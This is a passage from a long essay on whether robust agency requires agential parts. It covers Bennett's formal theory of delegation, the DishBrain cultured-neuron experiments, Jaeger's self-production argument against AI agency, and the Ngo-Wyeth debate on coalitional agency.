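The left side of the formula adds back the number of correct outputs that utility subtracts, so it equals the weakness of the weakest correct policy on the upper layer. The law therefore limits how weak a correct upper policy can be, given the weakness of the policy below.

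The proof counts possibilities in three steps:

1. The completions of an upper policy are all statements in the upper layer's language, so there cannot be more of them than there are statements.
2. Every statement is a selection of programs from the upper vocabulary. A vocabulary of *k* programs allows at most 2^*k* selections, so the language has at most 2^*k* statements.
3. Each completion of the lower policy contributes at most one program to the upper vocabulary. Several completions may share a truth set, but none can contribute two programs, so *k* is at most |Ext(πᵢ)|.

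Together, these steps give the law. In the example, the empty policy sets a ceiling of 2^4 = 16 statements for the upper layer, and the policy {a} sets a ceiling of 2^2 = 4. The upper layer reaches its ceiling in both cases, because every program in it is true in state 1 and no selection of programs contradicts itself. Adding one commitment to the lower policy therefore cuts the number of statements in the upper layer to a quarter.

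### From the theorem to computer hardware

Bennett concludes that frozen lower layers limit how well today's AI can adapt. He restricts this claim to prevailing engineering practice and notes that some hardware can change, such as a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure after manufacture. He also notes that lower layers can hold changeable data.

The following calculation uses Bennett's definitions but is not his. It concerns a processor with fixed circuits and *n* bits of memory free for software. The vocabulary contains two programs for each bit, one for "this bit is 0" and one for "this bit is 1". A completion of the processor's fixed policy can set each bit to 0, set it to 1 or leave it unmentioned, so there are 3^*n* consistent completions. With ten free bits, there are 59,049 completions, and the ceiling for the layer above is 2^59049, a number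 with more than 17,000 digits.

The ceiling overstates what the upper layer can express, because many selections of those programs contradict each other. But there are still at least 2^1024 consistent selections, and a real AI system's memory holds many billions of bits. A frozen processor can therefore leave an enormous amount of slack, Bennett's word for the room a policy leaves open. The ceiling restricts only systems that come close to it, and the theorem does not show that current AI does.

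The law concerns how much slack the lower layer leaves, regardless of how that layer uses it. Blank memory, for example, leaves a great deal of slack without learning anything or pursuing any goal. But blank memory will not solve a problem either, so slack in a layer is necessary for adaptation above it but not sufficient. Within this formalism, a goal is a constraint because it rules out some behaviour. Giving the parts goals could therefore lower the ceiling on adaptation, unless those goals also led the parts to open up options that a passive layer would lack.

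In his strongest answer, Bennett compares an abstraction layer to a window on the world. Engineers choose where a fixed window points, but an organism can move its window to a useful view by changing the policies of its lower levels. Where the window points determines which distinctions a system can draw, and even a vast number of useless distinctions would not make up for a missing one. A robot without a sense of touch cannot learn to feel a loose screw, however much memory it has. But the law compares quantities at a single moment. It does not compare a layer that changes over time with one that stays fixed, so the case for moving the window needs a separate argument.

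A second theorem connects delegation with the free energy principle, a theory in which organisms act to keep what they sense close to what they predict. Bennett assumes that all futures in which the system survives are equally good, so lowering free energy amounts to keeping as many of those futures open as possible. He calculates the free energy of an upper-layer policy as log₂|O| − log₂|Ω|, where O is the set of survivable futures and Ω is the subset that the policy leaves open. From the Law of the Stack he derives a lower bound of log₂|O| − |Ext(πᵢ)| and concludes that lowering free energy requires delegation.

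That floor never rises above zero. Bennett counts the survivable futures in the upper layer's language, which has at most 2^|Ext(πᵢ)| statements, so log₂|O| cannot exceed |Ext(πᵢ)|. Free energy as he defines it cannot fall below zero anyway, because a policy cannot leave open more survivable futures than exist. In the four-state example, the highest possible floor is 4 − 4 = 0 under the empty policy and 2 − 2 = 0 under {a}. A rigid lower layer may well deprive an organism of some of its futures, but proving this would require counting futures in terms that do not shrink with the vocabulary.

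### Weak policies and learning from few examples

The link between weakness and efficient learning comes from a separate result. When several policies fit everything a system has seen, the system needs a rule for choosing between them. Bennett recommends choosing the weakest, while a common alternative is to choose the one with the shortest description.

*Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) proves the advantage of weakness under one assumption. Suppose that a system has a policy for a small task, and that a larger task adds correct outputs from a set U of statements it has not met before. If every possible selection from U is equally likely, the chance that the policy also works for the larger task is:

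2^|Ext(π) ∩ U| / 2^|U|

With ten unseen statements, a policy that allows eight of them has a 1 in 4 chance, while one that allows five has a 1 in 32 chance.

In the real world, not every selection is equally likely. Unfamiliar situations usually resemble familiar ones in some respects, and a learner that expects the right kind of resemblance can do well with a narrower policy. In the formula, allowing an extra unseen output never lowers the chance of success, but an animal whose policy allows it to eat any unfamiliar mushroom could be poisoned.

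Bennett also reports experiments in which a system that preferred weaker policies outperformed one that preferred simpler policies by 110 to 500 per cent. The experiments did not vary how far down a system could adapt or whether its parts had goals. By Bennett's account, machine-learning systems do not typically optimise for either weakness or simplicity, so the losing system does not represent ordinary neural networks. If the advantage holds more widely, developers could try to gain it on the same chips by changing how software selects policies. Bennett would expect the fixed hardware to limit that gain, but the experiments did not test this.

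### Over-constrained systems and cancer

Delegation can go wrong when the parts no longer share a workable policy. In Bennett's formalism, a collective policy exists only if at least one policy is correct for every part. For example, a company might have three teams. The first can work under plan P or Q, the second under Q or R, and the third under Q or S. Only Q suits them all. If the head office forbids Q, the company has no collective plan, even though each team still has one it can follow.

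Bennett calls such a system over-constrained. Any group of parts that still has a workable policy is a "splinter", and in the example each team is a splinter. He proves that an over-constrained system can keep functioning only through splinters. The proof is that a policy that suited every part would belong to the set of shared policies, which is empty. He compares this state with cancer, though only as a formal analogy.

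Bennett advises constraining the parts as little as the system's purpose allows. The mathematics partly supports this, because relaxing a constraint can never remove a shared policy. But the parts also have to choose the shared policy, and the first team may still prefer P after the head office permits Q again. In Levin's account, cancer begins when a cell loses the electrical signals that tied it to its neighbours. That loss removes a constraint instead of adding one, so cancer looks more like a failure to choose the shared policy.

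Splintering also requires parts that can act independently. A transistor can fail, but it cannot break away and pursue its own goals, which agrees with Pezzulo and Levin's explanation of why robots do not get cancer. The analogy therefore describes a danger for systems with agential parts, the kind Bennett recommends. He speculates that overly tight safety rules for AI could cause the breakdown they are meant to prevent.

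### Cultured neurons that played Pong

Bennett's main example of a system with living parts is a culture of brain cells that learned to play the video game Pong. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew cortical cells from mouse embryos and human stem cells on chips covered with electrodes, and called the system DishBrain (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). Each chip held about a million cells, according to *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the system.

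Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells through the place and rate of stimulation. The computer read the cells' activity in two other areas and moved the paddle up or down according to which was more active. When the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a brief, predictable signal across all the electrodes. When it missed, they received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball then set off in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues expected the cells to organise their activity to avoid the unpredictable signal, as the free energy principle suggests.

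Over 399 sessions, average rallies were longer in the following fifteen minutes of play than in the first five for both the mouse and the human cells. Rallies did not grow longer when the chip held only the liquid in which cells grow, when cells moved the paddle without receiving information about the ball, or when random noise drove the paddle. The human cells began worse than several of the controls but ended slightly ahead of the mouse cells.

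Another 486 sessions tested the feedback. After each hit or miss, some cultures received the usual signals and others received silence. For a third group, the game continued after a miss. Only the cultures with the usual signals improved during a session, so the cells needed feedback on their actions as well as information about the ball's position. They did not improve significantly further on later days, so the experiment is stronger evidence of learning within a session than of a skill that builds up over days.

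The claim of sentience in the paper's title is contested. Kagan and colleagues call a system sentient if it responds to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Many people use the word to mean the capacity to feel, which a longer rally cannot demonstrate.

The brittleness argument depends on how the cells compare with AI, not on whether they feel anything, but none of the controls in the 2022 experiments was an artificial learner. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares the cultures with deep reinforcement learning, a method in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. Bennett cites earlier work on the same comparison and calls the cultures' sample efficiency remarkable.

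Even a clear win for the neurons would not show why they won. The cells keep themselves alive, but they also change their connections in ways that differ from the training of an artificial network, and either could explain faster learning. The information each learner receives also matters, since the cultures played better when Kagan and colleagues gave them more detailed signals about the ball. A comparison of energy use would have to include the energy needed to keep the cells alive. Rally length in an unchanged game measures learning, so testing robustness would require changing the paddle or the ball and measuring how much of the skill remained.

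### The experiments Bennett proposes

Bennett describes his paper as primarily conceptual and lists several experiments that could test its predictions. One would simulate a collective with an adjustable level of delegation, where decisions are either made locally or passed through a higher level. Researchers would change the environment abruptly and measure how many examples and how much energy the collective needed to recover. The flag simulations are similar but have no central controller.

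Another proposed experiment would compare two learning systems that have the same top-level objective and differ only in whether their lower layers can change. The system with changeable layers might be able to alter its firmware, signal routing or body shape. Bennett would compare how quickly the two adapted and, where possible, count the vocabulary available at each layer. This would test his claim about delegation much more directly than comparing neurons with software. To show that goals in the parts matter, the experiment would also need a third system, whose lower layers change just as freely but only on instructions from the top.

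## The argument that algorithms are not agents because they do not maintain themselves

In Bennett's formalism, a goal is a constraint on behaviour, whatever its origin. By contrast, Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, holds that a system is an agent only if its goals originate in the system itself. He compares organisms with computer programs and concludes that programs can imitate agents but will not become them, however large they grow.

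Jaeger starts from autopoiesis, or self-production, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the 1970s. An autopoietic system keeps making its own components. In a living cell, metabolism produces proteins, fats and nucleic acids. The proteins fold into working shapes only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. The cell's membrane, which is made of fats and proteins, maintains that composition by controlling what passes in and out. Jaeger calls this mutual dependence between processes organisational closure. A candle flame also depends on a flow of energy, but it does not use the energy to build structures that direct the flow.

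A cell must work constantly to stay in this condition, and it dies if it stops. For Jaeger, staying alive is therefore an organism's first goal, one that nobody had to give it. An agent must also act in ways that suit its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it swims towards food. A program has nothing comparable at stake, because people can delete it and later load a stored copy that runs as before.

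### The argument in steps

Jaeger argues in prose, but his reasoning comes down to five premises and two conclusions:

1. An agent sets and pursues goals of its own.
2. Only a system that produces and maintains itself has goals of its own, because they grow out of its need to keep existing.
3. Algorithms do not produce or maintain themselves. People supply their objectives, their data and the machines they run on.
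4. Therefore, algorithms are not agents.
5. To recognise which problems matter, a system needs something at stake, as an organism has.
6. An algorithm has nothing at stake and meets only problems that already have a well-defined form.
7. Therefore, algorithms will fail at problems that nobody has specified in advance.

The argument thus yields a claim about what deserves the name "agent" and a prediction about behaviour.

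None of the premises refers to the goals of a system's parts. Jaeger writes that living matter differs from non-living matter in its organisation, not its composition. Enzymes and fat molecules have no goals, but by his account a cell made of such molecules is an agent. He accepts the strong claim's conclusion that today's AI systems are not agents, but his reason contradicts the strong claim, because it implies that parts that are not agents do form an agent, provided that they produce one another.

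Giving a program a robot body would not change his conclusion. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run any program, but a cell has no such division. Its genes carry the instructions for enzymes, and the enzymes read and copy the genes, as if a program built the chip it ran on. A robot's sensors, its motors and the rules that connect them to its software all come from a factory.

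Jaeger grants that a program can simulate self-production, as some cellular automata have done since the mathematician John von Neumann's work. He expects any such simulation to leave out part of what an organism can do, and he notes that no current AI system uses the principle of self-production.

### Large worlds and small worlds

The prediction about behaviour depends on a distinction between small and large worlds, which Jaeger takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, such as chess, every problem has a starting state, a target state and a definite set of steps that might connect them. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, so an organism has to work out what the problem is before it can solve it.

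Jaeger argues that no algorithm can, in general, identify which features of a situation are relevant. An algorithm needs a defined set of features to search through, but defining that set already requires knowing which features are relevant. Bacteria avoid this regress because they have evolved mechanisms that distinguish food from poison.

This answer weakens the contrast. The bacterium inherited its response to sugar from ancestors that swam towards sugar and survived, rather than discovering for itself that sugar matters. Training can likewise settle which features a network responds to before the network meets a new situation. People choose the network's training objective and nobody chose one for the bacterium, but this difference does not show that only natural selection can produce a sense of what is relevant.

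Every input reaches a program in an explicit form, such as a number. The idea of a small world also assumes that the program's problems are therefore well defined, which does not follow. The robot vacuum that mistook a rug's edge for a staircase received exact brightness values but still had to interpret an ambiguous scene.

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) apply similar reasoning to affordances, the uses that an object offers. A coin is for paying, but it can also turn a screw or steady a wobbly table. They argue that nobody can list all such uses in advance, that algorithms therefore cannot deal with them, and that only organisms can exploit new ones.

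There may well be no complete list of an object's uses, but a program doesn't need one. A few rules of grammar generate endless sentences that nobody has written down, and a program that simulates shapes and forces might likewise find that a coin fits the slot of a screw. A defender of the argument could reply that the simulation has a fixed vocabulary, so if it leaves out electrical conductivity, the program will never find that the coin can complete a circuit. This objection is stronger, but it applies only to programs that cannot add to their own vocabulary, and it would take experiments to settle whether a learning system can.

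*Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance*, a robotics review, assumes instead that the insight that a rock could serve as a hammer must be computable from stored experience. It proposes a robot architecture that might learn to have such insights, but does not show that a robot can. In *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objects to the idea that AI systems lack an internal organisation with a history, because a language model carries the history of its training in its weights. That is a fair reply if "history" means memory, but storing a training history does not amount to the self-production that Jaeger and his co-authors have in mind.

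### Language models as talking libraries

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, examine how language models work and then judge them by three conditions for autonomous agency:

- **Individuality.** An agent is the product of its own activity. A language model is not, and its activity does not even affect it directly.
- **Normativity.** An agent generates its own norms or goals, which a language model does not.
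- **Interactional asymmetry.** An agent is the origin and lasting source of its dealings with its environment. A language model fails this condition in part.

They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". It can take part in tasks that have a purpose without having a purpose of its own.

Software around the model can supply some of what is missing. A program can prompt the model again after every action, so the model keeps working without a person, and can save notes that change what the model does later. The normativity condition would be harder to meet, because the person who starts the program still chooses the task.

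Barandiaran and Almendros disagree strongly with Jaeger about what language models can do. Jaeger sides with the critics who call the models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they stitch words together without any reference to meaning. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that such dismissive views lead people to overlook both the risks and the benefits of the technology. They describe an old truce in which machines had the rule-bound tasks and people kept open conversation and common sense. They think language models have ended it by translating with attention to context, learning a task from one example and explaining jokes, although with notable limitations. Jaeger writes that a purely formal system contains no double meanings, so a program that explains a pun is a problem for his view.

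Barandiaran and Almendros therefore still hold that algorithms should not be called agents, but they give up much of the prediction about how algorithms will behave. These positions are consistent because a definition of agency based on self-production does not require any particular behaviour. For the same reason, the definition does not help an engineer predict when a system will break.

### Whether imposed goals rule out agency

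Newer work also holds that AI systems have only borrowed goals. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current systems optimise outcomes that people have specified and so lack even basic agency, though they do not rule out artificial agents in future. They also compare today's systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, whose values came from others and who cannot critically revise them. Such people may lack autonomy, but they can still find another way home when a road is closed. The comparison suggests that imposed goals take away the freedom to choose one's ends but not the ability to pursue them.

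Organisms also have goals that do not serve their own survival. A worker honeybee, for example, can die after stinging an intruder. Jaeger acknowledges cases of self-sacrifice and says that most make sense because they benefit offspring or relatives. On that explanation, the bee's goal comes from a history of selection that the bee did not control. A trained network's aims also come from a history it did not control, so Jaeger has to explain why selection gives a system goals of its own and training does not.

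Veloz (2025), in *Toward aitiopoietic cognition*, accepts the contrast between organisms and machine learning but thinks research might close the gap. He suggests that artificial systems could be given intrinsic goals through evolutionary algorithms, materials that process information, and machines that regulate their own internal condition. He also notes that the mathematics of how goals emerge from self-maintenance is at an early stage, which makes it hard to tell when an artificial system has intrinsic goals.

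### Definitions that look at behaviour

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) uses a functional definition of agency based on earlier work by Kenton and colleagues. Its central idea is that an agent would change its policy if it learned that its actions had different effects. The definition requires that a system act towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes.

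If an electrician mixes up the wires of a heating and cooling system, the thermostat calls for heat, the room gets colder, and the thermostat keeps calling for heat. It has no representation of what its signals do, so it is not an agent by this definition. A robotic gripper that adjusts its grasp when one of its fingers responds weakly is an agent, even though a person chose the object it has to pick up. Miehling and colleagues call this autonomy of means and distinguish it from autonomy of ends, the ability to generate one's own goals. They place language models low on the scale for representing outcomes, based on the empirical claim that such models hold only correlations between prompts and responses.

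The functional definition ties agency to robustness, so a system that fails whenever its actions have new effects is less of an agent. The middle claim, that non-agent parts form only brittle agents, then becomes a claim about how much agency those parts can form.

Dennett's intentional stance depends even less on how a system is built. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, explains that one can predict a system's behaviour from the laws of physics, from what its designer built it to do, or from the beliefs and desires that would make sense of its behaviour. On this view, a system is an agent if only the third way captures certain regularities in what it does. For example, an observer who calculated the motion of every particle in a mouse would still miss the simple pattern that mice run from cats because they fear them.

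Formosa and colleagues say that when one takes this stance towards AI systems, the systems' goal-directedness is "more apparent than real". Dennett would reject this contrast because he thinks a pattern that predicts behaviour in this way is real. The more serious difficulty is that people see agents too easily. Wong mentions a classic experiment in which viewers attributed agency to moving geometric shapes. He thinks people would withdraw the attribution if they looked inside a system and found no plausible basis for it. But he also warns against requiring a familiar architecture, since nobody has shown in advance that other designs cannot support agency. He concludes that judging whether an AI system is an agent requires looking at both its behaviour and its internal organisation.

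### Comparing a whole with its parts

Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, sets out in full his proposal that agency depends on how a system's parts are organised. He asks only how much more agency the whole has than its parts, not whether the system is an agent in absolute terms.

An observer first decides what each part normally does. A ball, for example, rolls downhill. This choice can be arbitrary. When the parts depend on one another, their behaviours conflict, and Watson calls the unresolved conflicts frustration. Left alone, the system settles into an arrangement that no small change improves, even if a better one exists. If experience then reorganises the links between the parts, the system may settle into a different one. The whole has gained agency if the new arrangement leaves less frustration, judged by the behaviour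 the observer first chose for each part.

In symbols that are not Watson's own, the measure is:

gain in agency = F(arrangement before) − F(arrangement after)

Here F is the total frustration under the original constraints. Suppose a system has 100 constraints of equal weight and settles with an average of 20 unmet. If, after its links change, it settles with an average of 12 unmet, the gain is 8. Measuring both averages against the original constraints prevents the system from scoring well by making its problem easier.

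Watson's main example is a network of simple units whose connections represent the constraints. Occasional shocks scramble the units, and the network settles again, possibly into a different arrangement. Between shocks, a learning rule that uses no teacher or reward slightly reinforces whatever combinations of states the units have settled into. Good arrangements tend to be reachable from more starting points, so the network visits them more often, and learning makes them even easier to reach. After learning, the network finds good arrangements more often and can find some it has never visited. It sometimes passes through states with more frustration before reaching one with less.

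The units in this network only add up inputs and switch on or off. The observer assumes their "goals", so in this example a whole can have some agency although its parts have none, which fits Levin's view of agency as a matter of degree. But the result depends on the observer's choices, and Watson accepts that an organism's agency could change or vanish if someone described its parts differently. A language model has no obvious set of constraints among its weights, so anyone who applied the measure to it would have to choose a set and justify it.

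Watson also answers the premise that training imposes a network's behaviour from outside. He considers a tiny network that learns to respond when exactly one of two inputs is on. Its two inner units can divide the work in several ways. In one version, each unit detects one of the inputs without the other. In another, one unit detects "at least one" and the other "not both". Both versions get all four training examples right, but their outputs differ over about half the range of possible inputs. Which version develops depends on how the units adjust to each other as they learn, since neither the training examples nor any single unit settles it. A network can therefore have behaviour of its own outside its training, but this does not guarantee robustness, because one version must be wrong wherever the two differ.

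### Which premises evidence can test

The claim that an agent sets its own goals is a definition, so people can judge it only by whether it is useful. For instance, they can ask whether systems that meet the definition cope better with change than systems that do not.

The premise that only self-producing systems have goals of their own is partly empirical. There would be evidence against it if a system that did not produce itself came to pursue a stable aim that nobody had given it, and found new ways to pursue that aim when researchers blocked the old ones. Jaeger could call the aim a by-product of training, but to keep the premise testable, he would have to say beforehand how to tell such a by-product from a goal.

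The premise that algorithms do not maintain themselves is mostly true of current technology. A robot vacuum maintains itself slightly by returning to its charger when its battery runs low, but it follows a manufacturer's rule and cannot make a new battery. If machines repaired and rebuilt themselves, the premise would be false even if the definition of agency stayed the same.

The prediction about ill-defined problems is the easiest part of the argument to test. Researchers can put a system into an unfamiliar setting, withhold the goal and include misleading information, as some interactive games already do. Success would count against the claim that algorithms handle only problems someone has specified. It would not show that a system can decide which problems are worth solving, because the game's designer chose the goal. A test of whether a system can find new uses for objects would need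 objects invented after its training ended, so that it could not have read about the answer.

A failure in these tests would fit the prediction but would not show that a lack of self-maintenance caused it. Testing this would require comparing two otherwise identical machines, only one of which had to manage its own energy and repair its own damage. If that machine coped better with unfamiliar problems, the result would be evidence that self-maintenance is a source of robustness, even if none of the machine's parts had goals.

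## The dispute over whether a robust agent must contain smaller agents

Jaeger's argument puts a condition on the whole system and none on its parts. Richard Ngo, a researcher who left OpenAI to work independently, instead puts the condition on the parts. He proposes thinking of every agent as a coalition of subagents that cooperate and compete, and of each subagent as a smaller coalition. He calls this coalitional agency. Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of ideal agents, published a list of objections, and Ngo replied to some of them. Neither relies on anything specific to living matter, so their arguments apply as directly to AI systems as to animals.

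### Ngo's case for coalitions

Ngo starts from expected utility maximisation, the standard theory of rational choice. In this theory, an ideal agent has beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and goals, expressed as a utility function that gives every outcome a number. It chooses the strategy with the highest expected utility. He thinks the theory suits one-off choices from a fixed list but not agents that learn new concepts, because goals depend on concepts as much as beliefs do. In an earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, he gives the example of a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get his soul into heaven, and who then learns that there are no souls.

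He also thinks the theory combines agents badly. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and they merge into one maximiser. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the merged agent's utility should be a weighted average of theirs. If Alice's weight is *w* and she gets a share *a* of one cake, the utility is:

U = w·a + (1 − w)·(1 − a) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)·a

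When *w* is above one half, Alice should get the whole cake, and when it is below one half, Bob should. At one half, the merged agent doesn't care how the cake is divided, so no weight makes it prefer a fair split. Ngo proposes that Alice and Bob instead agree on a procedure that each does best by following, such as "I cut, you choose". Inside a mind, he suggests, subagents might make predictions by betting in a market, choose actions by auction and settle values by vote. He describes the whole proposal as vague and tentative.

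The cake example depends on assuming that each person's utility is proportional to their share. If utility is instead the square root of the share, a maximiser that weights both people equally divides the cake evenly. One commenter argued that two agents should want a merger that no alternative would improve on for both, and that a single maximiser can provide one. Another argued that even with proportional utility, Alice and Bob could each expect more cake on average if the merged agent gave it all to whichever of them was easier to supply. Ngo replied to the second commenter that this approach fails once the bargaining is less than ideal. Each side can gain by misstating how hard it is to supply, and whoever learns that they will get no cake has a reason to break the deal.

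Markets and votes of this kind organise parts that already have goals and may exaggerate to get their way, a problem that doesn't arise with passive parts such as temperature sensors. Ngo wants parts with goals in order to make the agent robust.

### What Wyeth reports and what Ngo wrote

The robustness claim comes largely from Wyeth's account of what Ngo said at a conference on the foundations of agency. According to Wyeth, Ngo claimed that agency should be redefined as cooperation among subagents, that an agent needs subagents to be robust in hard domains, where it has to invent new concepts, and that AIXI is irrelevant to understanding agency. AIXI is an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. It considers every computable explanation of its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it,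 but theorists use it as a standard.

Wyeth knew of no written version of these claims. In his reply, Ngo called one idea in Wyeth's summary "crucial": that forcing everything an agent knows into a single framework has drawbacks. Otherwise, his written position is milder than the one Wyeth reported. He writes that coalitions are a much better framework for understanding realistic agents, even ones far beyond human ability, and that coalitions and AIXI-like agents become alike as planning approaches perfection. The claim that subagents are *required* therefore comes from Wyeth's report, although Ngo did not reject it.

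Wyeth asked whether "robust" just meant acting roughly like an agent with clear beliefs and goals. Ngo said no, and called his notion of robustness "pre-theoretic" for now. He has not committed to the plainer sense of the word, in which a robot vacuum is robust if it keeps working after someone moves the sofa.

### The regress

If every agent must consist of subagents, Wyeth objects, the division never ends. His objection works as follows:

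1. Suppose that every agent contains a smaller agent.
2. A body or a machine has a limited number of levels, and the atoms at the bottom are not agents.
3. Anyone who keeps dividing an agent will therefore reach an agent with no smaller agent inside it.
4. This contradicts the supposition. Either there are no agents at all, or some agents consist entirely of non-agential parts.

The strong claim, that every agent must contain smaller agents, is false in general, because agents exist and the regress has to end somewhere. Fitch can avoid the regress by stopping at the cell and saying that higher cognition needs cells specifically. But then he has to explain why goalless molecules can form an agent and goalless transistors cannot. Jaeger would answer that a cell produces itself, which is a fact about how the whole is organised.

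Ngo accepts that the division into smaller agents stops. He writes that after enough steps, one reaches agents in domains so simple that they hardly need new concepts. One might recognise shapes in the visual field. Another might pick up a cup, with a goal that covers about a second and scores 1 for lifting the cup, 0 for failing and −10 for knocking it over. At this scale, Ngo sees little difference between a planner and a rule of thumb. If the cup-lifting agent has no subagents, he too accepts that an agent can arise from parts that are not agents.

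The regress does not refute the middle claim, because it shows only that some agent has parts that are not agents, which leaves open how well that agent copes with change. Ngo can say that the cup-lifting agent is brittle by itself but that a large coalition of such agents is robust. To refute the claim, an opponent needs a robust agent that contains no agents. A bacterium is a natural candidate, since many bacteria survive heat, starvation and poisons. Ngo could reply that a bacterium never has to invent a concept, and Levin that the networks of molecules inside it already solve small problems of their own.

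Levin's reply leads to a gradualist way out of the regress, which Mateusz Bagiński describes in *Notes on Compositional Agency*. If agency comes in degrees, a system with an agency score of *x* could consist of parts that score *x* − ε, where ε is relatively small. Those parts could be divided in the same way, down to parts with almost no agency, so agents don't suddenly appear at any level.

But only five steps lead from an organism down through organ, tissue, cell and molecular network to a single molecule. If a person scores 100 for agency and a molecule close to 0, the average step is about 20, which is not a slight difference. A gradualist who accepts steps that large in bodies needs a reason to object to the step between a neural network and its weights. The circuits that form during training might also provide levels in between.

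### Which parts count as subagents

Ngo privately suggested a sharper criterion to Bagiński, that a part is a subagent only if it has situational awareness. Bagiński takes this to mean that the part responds strategically to its place in the wider world to advance its purposes. Ngo makes a similar assumption in *Coalitional agency*, that an agent's goals behave like subagents that know their situation and try to preserve themselves. He grants that the assumption becomes less plausible at lower levels.

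By this test, the cup-lifting agent is probably not a subagent, and a skin cell may not be one either. Ngo's clearest cases are broad worldviews and long-held ambitions, which are very different from Levin's cells. Evidence that cells make a body robust therefore does little to show that a mind needs a coalition of worldviews.

In *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents*, Bagiński borrows three categories that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith used to classify things that reproduce. A simple agent has no agents among its parts, just as a bacterium contains no smaller self-sufficient reproducers. A collective agent contains other agents, as an animal contains cells that can reproduce. A scaffolded agent reaches its goals only by using agentic machinery that is not its own, as a virus uses a cell to copy itself. Bagiński agrees that dividing a collective agent must eventually lead to simple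 agents.

His example of scaffolded agents is the goals in a human mind, which take turns using the person's ability to plan. Such a mind would have many aims but only one planner, so it could have conflicts without containing several complete agents. Ngo and Wyeth do not discuss this arrangement.

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit seeks a mathematical theory of agents within agents, and he requires that agents combine into another agent rather than something else, such as a contract. This requirement is awkward for Ngo, who admits that a decision procedure like "I cut, you choose" has no beliefs or goals of its own. Ngo hopes that in a richer procedure market prices could count as beliefs and vote results as goals, but he has not proved that they can.

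Kulveit judges whether a group is an agent by whether attributing beliefs and desires to it helps predict its behavior, as in Dennett's intentional stance. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns a similar idea into a formal criterion and uses it to measure how much collective agency different voting systems show.

A commenter on Kulveit's post sketched a case in which two agents fail this sort of test as a pair, so having agents as parts is not enough to make the whole an agent. Each player can choose heads, tails or a fair coin toss, and both choose the toss. Tossing makes sense for a player who expects the other to exploit a fixed choice. But no goal makes two random tosses the uniquely best choice for the pair, because the pair could pick its favourite outcome directly.

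### Programs without subagents

Wyeth also offers counterexamples, such as a basic chess engine, which has a goal but no subagents. The engine examines its possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own next moves, then scores the resulting positions with a fixed formula. It picks the move that leads to the highest score, assuming the opponent makes the best replies.

In his reply, Ngo mentions Stockfish, a very strong chess program that will break every rule of thumb when it has calculated far enough ahead to justify the move. Ngo thinks an agent that plans this well no longer needs to care about robustness, but that nobody can plan so precisely in the real world. He adds that neural chess engines can still exploit such a program, although Stockfish itself has used a small neural network since 2020. The rules of chess never change, so an engine's success at chess is weak evidence of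 robustness.

MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that approximates AIXI on an ordinary computer, is a better counterexample because it has to learn. It keeps a weighted mixture of many simple models that predict the next observation from recent history, and it shifts weight towards the models that predict well. It chooses an action by sampling possible futures from the mixture and comparing their average rewards. Wyeth reports that it learns a wide variety of games from scratch with minimal tuning.

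Ngo did not respond to this example. He skipped Wyeth's cases from machine learning and biology, saying that his and Wyeth's intuitions differed too much to settle in writing. He could have pointed out that the designers fix the set of possible models in advance, so the program never invents a concept in his sense, and that learning many games separately does not show that a skill survives a change of conditions. But he could not easily call the models subagents, because they only make predictions and the reward belongs to the program as a whole.

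### A veto from outside the plan

Ngo's best argument for subagents concerns an agent whose parts describe the world in different ways. Suppose one part has devised a clever, convoluted plan. A second part predicts from its rules of thumb that the plan will fail, but cannot find the flaw because it does not think in the plan's terms. Ngo wants the second part to be able to object anyway.

A trading firm might face the same problem. A mathematician proves that a strategy cannot lose money, and an older trader cannot follow the equations but has seen similar strategies ruin other firms. If the firm listened only to objections written as equations, it would ignore most of what the trader knows. Ngo compares merging two such viewpoints to merging political factions, where the combined party usually neglects something that one of the factions cared about.

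The argument supports adding a second judge with independent evidence, but it is less clear that the judge needs goals. A smoke detector has no goals, yet it can interrupt a cook who is certain that nothing is burning. An engineer could likewise train a separate network to estimate how often plans of a certain type fail. Wyeth takes a similar position. He accepts that an agent may need several incompatible models, but he doesn't want them to compete. He suspects that good algorithms for combining them exist, though he does not name one.

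A judge with goals of its own might look for evidence against the plan, or find another way to object after the planner ignored it. It might also object to a good plan to keep its influence. Ngo recognises a related problem in *Coalitional agency*. When many subagents have a say in every decision, the divisions between them can break down, as they do between departments in a badly run company.

### Cells, colonies and machine learning

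Ngo used animal cells as an example of subagents. Wyeth replies that large animals have many cells because cell size is limited, not for robustness. A cell exchanges food and waste through its surface. If its diameter doubles, its surface grows fourfold and its volume eightfold, so each unit of volume has half as much surface. Computer engineers face no such limit. Wyeth writes that agency in computers first appears at the highest level, when developers train a language model on a whole cluster of machines, though he allows that the model might contain subagents.

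Ngo did not answer, but one could reply that the size limit explains why a body has many cells, not why each cell can do so much. The flatworms that grew barium-resistant heads depended on what their cells could do, whatever the reason for having cells. Wyeth's point does show that we cannot conclude that robustness requires cells just because animals are made of them.

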